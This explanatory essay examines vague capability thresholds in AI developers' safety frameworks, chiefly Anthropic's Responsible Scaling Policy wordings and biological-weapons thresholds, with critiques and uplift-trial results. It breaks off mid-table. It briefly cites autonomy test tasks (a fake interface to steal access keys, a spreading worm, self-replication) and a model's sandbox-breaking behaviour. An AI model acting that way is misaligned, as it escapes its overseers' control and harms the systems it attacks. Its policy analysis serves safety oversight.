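# Vague capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks, and how to make them concrete

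## What a capability threshold is and where its wording can be vague

Several companies that build advanced AI systems publish a safety framework, a policy that ties a model's safeguards to the dangerous things the model could help someone do. The central part of such a policy is the capability threshold, a level of a dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards than it gives its ordinary products. The ability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Some safeguards prevent the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and others prevent users from getting dangerous help from the model.

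ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano in 2023. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, turned it into a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect on 19 September 2023. Around the time of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, other companies promised to write their own frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found thresholds for cyberattacks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and a few smaller developers. It also reported that six firms had not yet published the frameworks they had promised.

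These policies share an if-then form. The developer tests a model for the ability and, if the result reaches the threshold, either puts the stronger safeguards in place or withholds the model. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts that a good policy needs: limits (observations that would show it is unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One of its examples is a language model good enough at biology to help build a weapon. If users could still get that help, the developer should not deploy the model, even inside the company. If thieves could still get the weights, the developer should secure them as well as it can and train no more models of that kind until its security improves.

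In its version, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too strict. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready.

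To apply a capability threshold, somebody has to be able to tell whether a model has reached it, and they can judge only by the threshold's wording and whatever tests go with it.

### The 2023 sentence, item by item

Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could produce some weapons-related information but not reliably enough to be useful. When Anthropic announced the policy, it described ASL-3 systems as those that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared to non-AI baselines", and gave search engines and textbooks as examples of a baseline. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing low-level autonomous capabilities, meaning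 early signs that it could copy itself and sustain itself without human help.

A tester needs seven pieces of information to check a model against the misuse sentence. The full policy, which is more than twenty pages long, provides some of them.

| Item | What a testable threshold states | What Anthropic wrote in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | The attackers' skill, money and number | Partly fixed: non-state attackers are the first concern, leaving out about ten groups with state-level resources; no level of skill |
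| Task and outcome | What the attacker is trying to do, and how bad success would be | Partly fixed: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; no particular weapon or attack |
| Baseline | What the attacker would have without the model | Mostly fixed: search engines, textbooks and the like; other companies' language models do not count |
| Size of effect | How much extra help or extra risk is enough | Open: "substantially" |
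| Elicitation and tools | How hard testers try to get the best out of the model, and with what | Fixed: the best techniques known, at under 1% of the cost of training |
| Accepted evidence | Which tests count, and what score | Open: misuse tests still in development |
| Decision rule | Which result leads to which action, including an unclear result | Partly fixed: detailed steps once a test triggers, but no misuse result that triggers it |

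Anthropic did best on elicitation, testers' effort to draw out a model's top performance. The techniques that count include fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), clever prompting and giving the model tools. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not keep it below the level. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly undo that training within the same 1% of cost.

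The baseline is nearly as good, but its wording is inconsistent. The announcement refers to "non-AI" baselines, a table in the policy refers to a "non-LLM" baseline (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot), and a footnote excludes "other advanced AI systems". A specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins is AI but not an LLM, so the comparison group could use it under the table's wording but not under the announcement's. The difference probably mattered little in 2023, but it would matter more to anyone running an actual experiment.

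The threshold does not specify how large the effect must be. An appendix describes the planned tests as a search for information good enough that it "significantly enables catastrophic misuse", which replaces one word of degree with another. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in the same appendix, which lists defining a significant increase in risk as work still to do and "what increase in risk is meaningful" as a question on which experts disagreed.

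For the autonomy half of ASL-3, Anthropic instead named five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. They included building a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal access keys, which work like passwords, and writing a simple computer worm that spreads to unprotected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with about $1,000 of computing per try, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. The tasks were placeholders and the 50% line was a deliberately cautious guess, so the figures are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. But two people with the same test results would have agreed on whether the model had reached the threshold, which nobody could promise for a word like "substantially".

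### Three different faults

People call all sorts of thresholds vague, and the complaint covers at least three faults that need different repairs.

The simplest kind of vague wording is a word of degree with no number attached. Microsoft's framework has a threshold at which a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill, where uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it. Jackson and colleagues found "material", "significant" and "reasonably" used the same way elsewhere, and they object that such words leave each reader to decide where the threshold lies. Magic, a small AI developer, did use a number for one of its cyber thresholds, a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But the same passage also describes a talented computer science undergraduate who,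 with three months and $1 million of computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, and it gives no number for that chance.

A threshold can also be vague because it lacks a baseline for comparison. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "sufficient uplift" in Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which doesn't specify what the model must be more helpful than. Amazon's thresholds do give a baseline, requiring material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon also names a way to measure uplift, the uplift study, which is a controlled trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Such a trial produces a number, but Amazon's thresholds are still vague because "material" doesn't specify how large that number must be.

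The choice of comparison matters as much as having one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose that each new model raises a risk by 20% over the one before, and that nobody considers 20% substantial. After five models the risk is about two and a half times what it was, but no single comparison has shown a substantial increase. In its 2023 footnote, Anthropic guarded against part of this problem by writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

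Other thresholds have a fairly clear meaning but no agreed test. One of Anthropic's later thresholds concerns a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which most people in the field would roughly understand. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Clearer wording would not have helped much, because Anthropic lacked a way to measure the capability.

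### Why a relative increase is not enough

Even if a company replaced "substantially increase" with "double", the threshold would be incomplete, because the added risk depends on how high the risk is without the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophic biological attack would kill 10,000 people. If the yearly chance of an attack without the model is one in a million, doubling it adds an average of one death per century. If the chance is one in a hundred, doubling it adds an average of 100 deaths per year. Most people would call either doubling "substantial", although the second adds ten thousand times as much risk as the first.

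If the baseline risk is *p* and the model multiplies it by *r*, the added risk is (*r* − 1) × *p*. "Substantially" might refer to *r* or to the added risk, and the two can rank models differently. A model that raises a one-in-a-hundred risk by 1% adds one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times what a model adds by doubling a one-in-a-million risk. A rule that applies only to doublings would therefore miss the model that adds more risk.

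Calculating the added risk from the relative figure requires knowing *p*. Anthropic's 2023 appendix lists the current level of risk as one of the points experts disputed.

### Limits on capability and limits on risk

Older industries mostly avoid this problem by using risk thresholds, which set a limit on harm itself, expressed as a probability and a severity. Ziosi and colleagues give two standard examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

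AI developers use capability as a stand-in for risk because a company can test a model before release but has no way to count the people who might misuse it. Such a test leaves out most of what turns an ability into harm, such as how many attackers there are, what else they need, and how good the defences are. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to justify safeguards and to decide how strong they should be, because the safeguards are no longer tied to a specific way harm could happen.

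The ASL-3 misuse sentence serves as a capability threshold, but it is worded as an increase in risk and specifies neither an ability nor a probability. A tester who had perfectly measured a model's knowledge of biology could not apply it without a theory of who the attackers are. A risk analyst who had that theory would still have no figure to compare the risk with. Anthropic accepted that this wording could let an unchanged model drop from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if the world's defences against biological attack improved.

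Some outsiders did propose figures. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggested that a company choose a yearly risk limit for ASL-4 and set the ASL-3 limit at a hundredth of it. If the ASL-4 limit were one in 10,000, the ASL-3 limit would be one in a million.

### Campos's criticism and the reply

Simeon Campos, who was then working on AI standards in European and international bodies, criticized this gap in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that risk management starts by stating how much risk is acceptable, in likelihood and severity, and that the scaling policies skipped this step and went straight to symptoms. One of his examples was Anthropic's claim that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred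 or one in a thousand, so if such a model did survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had misjudged the risk or been unlucky.

Campos also questioned a fairly specific threshold. ARC Evals had illustrated a bioweapons limit with a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree do as well as specialists with PhDs do without AI. That wording includes an attacker, a baseline and a rough size of effect. Campos asked why the line should be at "most", and whether it would be fine if only 10% of those graduates could do it. Even exact wording can't settle those questions unless the threshold is based on a limit on harm. He wanted a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that a given state steals an ASL-3 model and the chance that a weapon follows, with the methods and results made public. He responded to the objection that nobody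 had the data by saying that nuclear engineers had made such estimates in the 1970s, when they also understood rare accidents poorly.

Campos also asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system causes human extinction, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. These answers are very weak evidence of the actual risk, but they suggest that a reader could believe a model was this dangerous and still think it fit Anthropic's description of ASL-3.

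The defenders acknowledged that the policies were incomplete. METR wrote that the science of testing for catastrophic risks "is very new", and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. Anthropic compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it, and expected to rewrite its policy often. On this view, a precise number in 2023 would have been a guess, and looser wording left room for better evidence. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by an advocate of these policies, adds that even a preliminary policy lowers risk, because it makes safeguards urgent and makes a pause more likely if the safeguards are late. Neither its author nor METR thought voluntary policies could replace regulation, and METR saw them partly as practice for later rules.

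The science is young, which is a fair reason to leave out a probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker reason to leave "substantially" without even a provisional test, since Anthropic wrote one for autonomy in the same document. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days past the three-month interval, that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without changing the policy, and that its methods could not establish the safety margin it had promised in one area. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval to six months. A defender of the vague wording can say that early numbers turn out wrong. But Anthropic could identify these lapses only because the policy set specific requirements, which "substantially" does not.

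Jackson and colleagues worry that, with adaptable wording, a threshold can shift over time along with the models it is supposed to catch. Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy by May 2026. The February 2026 rewrite introduced regular Risk Reports, which the company describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. These reports are closer to what Campos had asked for than anything in the 2023 text.

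## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the 2023 misuse sentence with thresholds for particular abilities. An AI Safety Level now meant a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model, and the thresholds determined which set a model needed. In May 2025 the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons became the first to bring a Claude model under ASL-3 safeguards. Since then Anthropic has reworded that threshold twice and applied it to a series of stronger models, so its history shows how a company acts on a word like "significantly" when it has a product to release.

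### The wordings of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defines the CBRN-3 threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic technical background. The announcement of the policy's 2024 rewrite, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, instead refers to a model that can "meaningfully assist" people in making such weapons.

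This wording describes the attacker and their goal more clearly than the 2023 sentence does, but it is no clearer about how much help counts.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, effective 14 May 2025, defines the threshold more fully. Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Fixing the comparison at 2023 prevents the "boiling frog" problem of a moving baseline. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison "is hard to make in practice". Volunteers recruited in 2025 had spent two years using newer chatbots, and they would keep what they had learned even if a tester took those tools away.

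The two definitions in version 2.2 also differ in whether they use "and" or "or". The summary table covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix covers help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that was very good at planning how to obtain a weapon but useless for the later steps would cross the threshold under the appendix's definition but arguably not under the table's.

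Anthropic acknowledged the missing quantity in another footnote, writing "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It said it keeps a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treats the list as sensitive, but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The secrecy is reasonable because a public list would show attackers which kinds of help matter most, but it also prevents the public from checking the most concrete version of the threshold.

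Version 2.1 had also added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic defined this as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Unlike the word "significantly", this definition specifies the team's skill level before and after the model's help. However, companies cannot test for it directly, because they cannot recruit a state bioweapons team to compare their volunteers with.

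### How Claude Opus 4 came under ASL-3

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently below" the CBRN-3 threshold. If it could not, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and strengthen its safeguards, even without finding that the model had crossed it. This is precautionary activation. Anthropic noted in a footnote that there could be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

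To show that a model was far enough below, Anthropic had to do four things:

- make a convincing case that it had identified the most likely and most damaging routes to harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it, even with its safety training removed;
- forecast informally how much further training and better techniques would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

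Anthropic had stopped naming its tests in the policy in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough. They then had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. One of these two officers also decided what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous.

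The rule specified which way a doubtful case should go, but its wording was still vague. "Sufficiently below" and "strong evidence" are no more exact than "significantly help".

Claude Opus 4 was such a case. The biological tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included questions about virology and bioweapons, computational biology tasks, a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, probing by outside experts, and trials of uplift in bioweapons acquisition. Anthropic still could not rule out the kind of help that called for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.

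The acquisition trials came closest to the threshold's wording, because CBRN-3 is about how much better people do with the model. Most of the other tests measured what the model knew or could do by itself. Such a trial can produce an uplift ratio, which is the average score of people who had the model divided by the average score of those who did not. Version 2.2 does not set a ratio that counts as significant, so someone who had read only the policy could not have known beforehand which result would lead to ASL-3.

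A published ratio would have been an improvement, but a smaller one than it might seem, because the ratio depends on how able the comparison group is. In an invented example, people without the model score 20 out of 100 on a plan and people with it score 50, an uplift of 2.5. If a more able comparison group had scored 40, the same 50 would give an uplift of only 1.25. Even a perfect 100 would then give only 2.5, so a threshold of three could never be reached. Doubling a plan's score also does not double the likelihood of an attack.

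A published ratio also probably would not have changed the decision on Opus 4. If the threshold had been a ratio of three and the trial had measured 2.5 with a wide margin of error, Anthropic still could not have ruled out that the model had crossed it, and its rule would still have required ASL-3. Publishing the ratio would instead have helped outsiders check the reasoning and notice if the threshold changed for the next model.

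### The 2026 wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and reorganised the weapons thresholds. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and split chemical and biological weapons into two thresholds, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons. Anthropic's system cards, which report each model's abilities and risks, call these CB-1 and CB-2 respectively. Anthropic changed the CB-2 wording again on 26 May, and the later text appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July.

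| Threshold | Attacker | Help required | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (May 2025) | People with a basic science background, funding and up to a year | "Significantly assist" | Any CBRN weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| CBRN-4 (May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Lifts entry-level PhD biologists to about the level of a world-class state team | No scale given | None given |
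| CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None given |
| CB-2 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | "Significantly help" | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | None given |
| CB-2 (from May 2026) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists, "e.g., hundreds", from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

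CB-1 is mostly the old CBRN-3 threshold with a minimum level of harm added. It is less exact in other respects, because Anthropic no longer states the 2023 baseline, the funding or the one-year limit alongside it. This has mattered little in practice, because Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 and kept the safeguards on.

CB-2 is where the wording could affect a decision. The February version used "significantly help" again, this time for expert teams. The later version instead required the model to do for a team what the team would otherwise have to recruit a rare specialist to do. Footnotes specify the kind of team, roughly how many such specialists there are, how bad the result would be and what the comparison is. This is the most concrete wording Anthropic has used for biological weapons, though it still does not name a test or a score.

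ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks changes to AI companies' documents, reports that Anthropic described the May change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept in full, because the change lowered the harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to about as bad as COVID-19, and raised the amount of help the model must provide. A model that halved the time an expert team needed, but left it dependent on a specialist, would "significantly help" the team without replacing anyone, so it would have met that part of the February threshold but would fail the May one.

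### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 not crossed

Two weeks after the change, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards. According to their *System Card* (2026), the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still concluded that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment".

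The two statements are consistent under the May wording, since a model can give a team a great deal of help without standing in for a world-leading specialist. They would have been very difficult to reconcile under the February wording, because "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" means almost the same as "significantly help threat actors". Anthropic would have had to rest its decision on the scale of the harm alone. That argument might have succeeded, because "far beyond" COVID-19 is a demanding standard and the quoted words about uplift give no scale. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the threshold to get Mythos 5 under it, and the new text is better. But a reader who saw only the February policy and the June finding could reasonably have expected the opposite result.

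Anthropic made similar decisions about later models. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This was an easier case because Anthropic considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also placed a more capable model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards.

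MCNAIR, an outside group, objected that the September decision was based on too little new testing. Its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reported that, as far as the group knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design exercise that Anthropic had introduced on 28 May with Claude Opus 4.8. If that is correct, Anthropic then released Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 without adding an automated test for CB-2, even though the threshold was getting harder to judge. The group wanted Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent assessments of the risk.

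*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes results of human trials from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Each participant worked with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. When asked whether they could have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said it would have been impossible.

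Other results were much weaker. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as very capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated minor variations on existing work as novel ideas.

Which of these results should count depends on what CB-2 means. The estimate of working days rose by nearly 80% from one model to the next, and if speeding up experts were enough, that would be serious evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. If the model has to replace a specialist, the feasibility scores and the poor judgment matter more, because judgment is a large part of what a specialist provides. The policy's text supports the second interpretation. MCNAIR, however, describes Anthropic's assessment as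 covering whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them, and acceleration is not in the current definition. (The participants' answers are the weakest of the evidence either way, since they are opinions about what people could have done and not a comparison with a group that worked without the model.)

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 looks right under the threshold as written, and thezvi agreed with it but criticized the method. He wrote that the numbers go up with each model and Anthropic then decides by feel whether they have gone up enough, and he asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The May wording is careful, but it does not specify one. People can agree that a feasibility score of 3 falls short of the end point it describes, but they could easily disagree about a 6.

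### Whether precaution makes the vagueness harmless

In a review of the first two and a half years, published with version 3.0, Anthropic said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. It called biology an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

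One response is that a vague threshold matters little as long as the company errs on the safe side. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so nobody had to settle what "significantly" meant. Anthropic later reported that it had done this "at reasonable costs", so little was lost if the model was in fact below the threshold.

This argument is weaker when the safeguards cost more. Let *p* be the chance that a model is past the threshold, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth using when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *H* is 100 and *C* is 1. Then *p* only has to be above 1%, and experts whose estimates run from 5% to 60% will all recommend the safeguards. If *C* is 30, *p* has to be above 30%, and the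 same experts will disagree. A vague threshold is therefore tolerable when safeguards cost little, because almost any estimate leads to the same action. When they are expensive, the company needs to know how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, and that is hard to estimate if the threshold is vague.

Even for ASL-3, Anthropic expected in version 2.2 that security alone would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. It also narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to it. This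 is plausible, but the change also means that the company that has to take the precautions partly decides how demanding they are.

The safeguards also burden users. On Fable, classifiers (smaller AI models that check requests and answers) block most biology research tasks, and a weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work that could help an attacker, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently thought that most of the blocked requests had been harmless. Fable 5.2 reduced blocks by about another 40% compared with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards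 are as robust as before. Biomedical organisations can also apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The safeguards have hindered researchers, but Anthropic has been able to reduce that burden, which supports the view that the downsides of caution were manageable at this level.

The evidence points the other way at higher capability levels. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined. By February 2026 it thought that the strong protections in its earlier policy might be "outright impossible" for one company to put in place without collective action. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers SL5, its own highest standard for protecting model weights, "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic then restructured the policy before reaching those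 levels. Under version 3.4, its own plan for CB-2 is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. CB-2 would probably call for tighter security, at about RAND's SL4, but Anthropic now recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't promise to follow the recommendation alone.

The rule for doubtful cases also changed. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The 2026 policy has no such rule for CB-2, but requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic applied the next level of safeguards to Opus 4 because of doubt, but it kept its finding that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were below CB-2 despite expressing doubt. A "much less clear judgment" probably would not have met the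 2025 policy's demand for strong evidence that a model lacks the necessary skills.

The practical difference may have been small in 2026, because Fable already blocks most biology research, which provides much of the extra protection that Anthropic plans for CB-2. If so, activating CB-2 as a precaution would have taken little extra effort, and it is odd that Anthropic did not do it. One possible reason is that a company that declares the threshold crossed also has to discuss whether it meets the industry-wide standard, which includes security that Anthropic has not promised. The record is consistent with the view that precaution makes up for vague wording only when the safeguards are practical to adopt.

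Anthropic itself pointed out another drawback of precaution. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Being unable to rule out that its model had reached the threshold was a sensible reason to protect the model, but it turned out to be a weak argument for persuading others. To get firmer evidence, Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

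## A randomised laboratory trial of uplift

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is an uplift study, which researchers run much as they would test a drug:

1. They recruit people who resemble the threshold's threat actor. If the threshold concerns people with a basic science background, professional virologists are the wrong participants.
2. They assign each person at random to one of two groups, called arms. One arm uses only the internet and provides the baseline, and the other uses the internet and the model. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, so any difference in their results comes from either the model or chance.
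3. Before anyone starts, they write down the main outcome and the statistical test they will use. Otherwise they could make a dozen comparisons and report the most striking one.
4. They compare success rates. The rate with the model divided by the rate without it is the risk ratio, so a ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference and a ratio of 2 means that people succeeded twice as often with it.

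### The first trials, on paper

RAND and OpenAI both published trials in January 2024 that tested planning and written answers, with no laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to plan a biological attack, and experts scored the plans. According to Walsh (2024), there were 15 teams of three people and four attack scenarios, and some teams had one of two unnamed chatbots as well as the internet. The plans made with chatbots were not clearly better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a p-value of 0.64 for the comparison, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

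RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought the stronger claim that language models do not increase the risk was an overstatement, because the study tested only people's ability to make a plan. With only fifteen teams, the trial could also easily have missed a substantial effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Each participant answered five written tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. According to a footnote, the accuracy result would have been significant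 if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

OpenAI also tried a threshold, treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a cause for concern. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, though again the differences were not statistically significant. But OpenAI could not tell how large an increase would be dangerous, and it called for research on that question. It also pointed out that the usual statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

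### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study in which novices attempted a real laboratory procedure with or without OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the first large trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum partly funded the trial, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with its design and operations.

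Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician assigned 76 of them to the internet arm and 77 to the model arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

The internet arm could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The model arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. All participants took a four-hour course on using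 language models before they were randomly assigned to an arm.

The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. For safety, the virus was harmless and the tasks did not form a usable procedure. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

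Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the arms together, so the assessors did not know which arm a sample came from. The researchers cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they could give participants only small volumes of DNA. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one result.

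### What happened to the success rates

Four of the 77 people in the model arm (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, and Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data.

A hand calculation gives nearly the same range. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65, which gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.8. The two largest terms, 1/4 and 1/5, come from the nine people who succeeded, so the other 144 participants do little to narrow the range. If two more people in the model arm had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2 and the rough interval would have reached 3.7.

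Whether these models "significantly help" novices therefore depends on how large an increase the phrase requires. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of a fivefold increase in the number of novices who finish this work, but it did not establish whether they reached a twofold increase.

The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to the models:

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
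|---|---|---|
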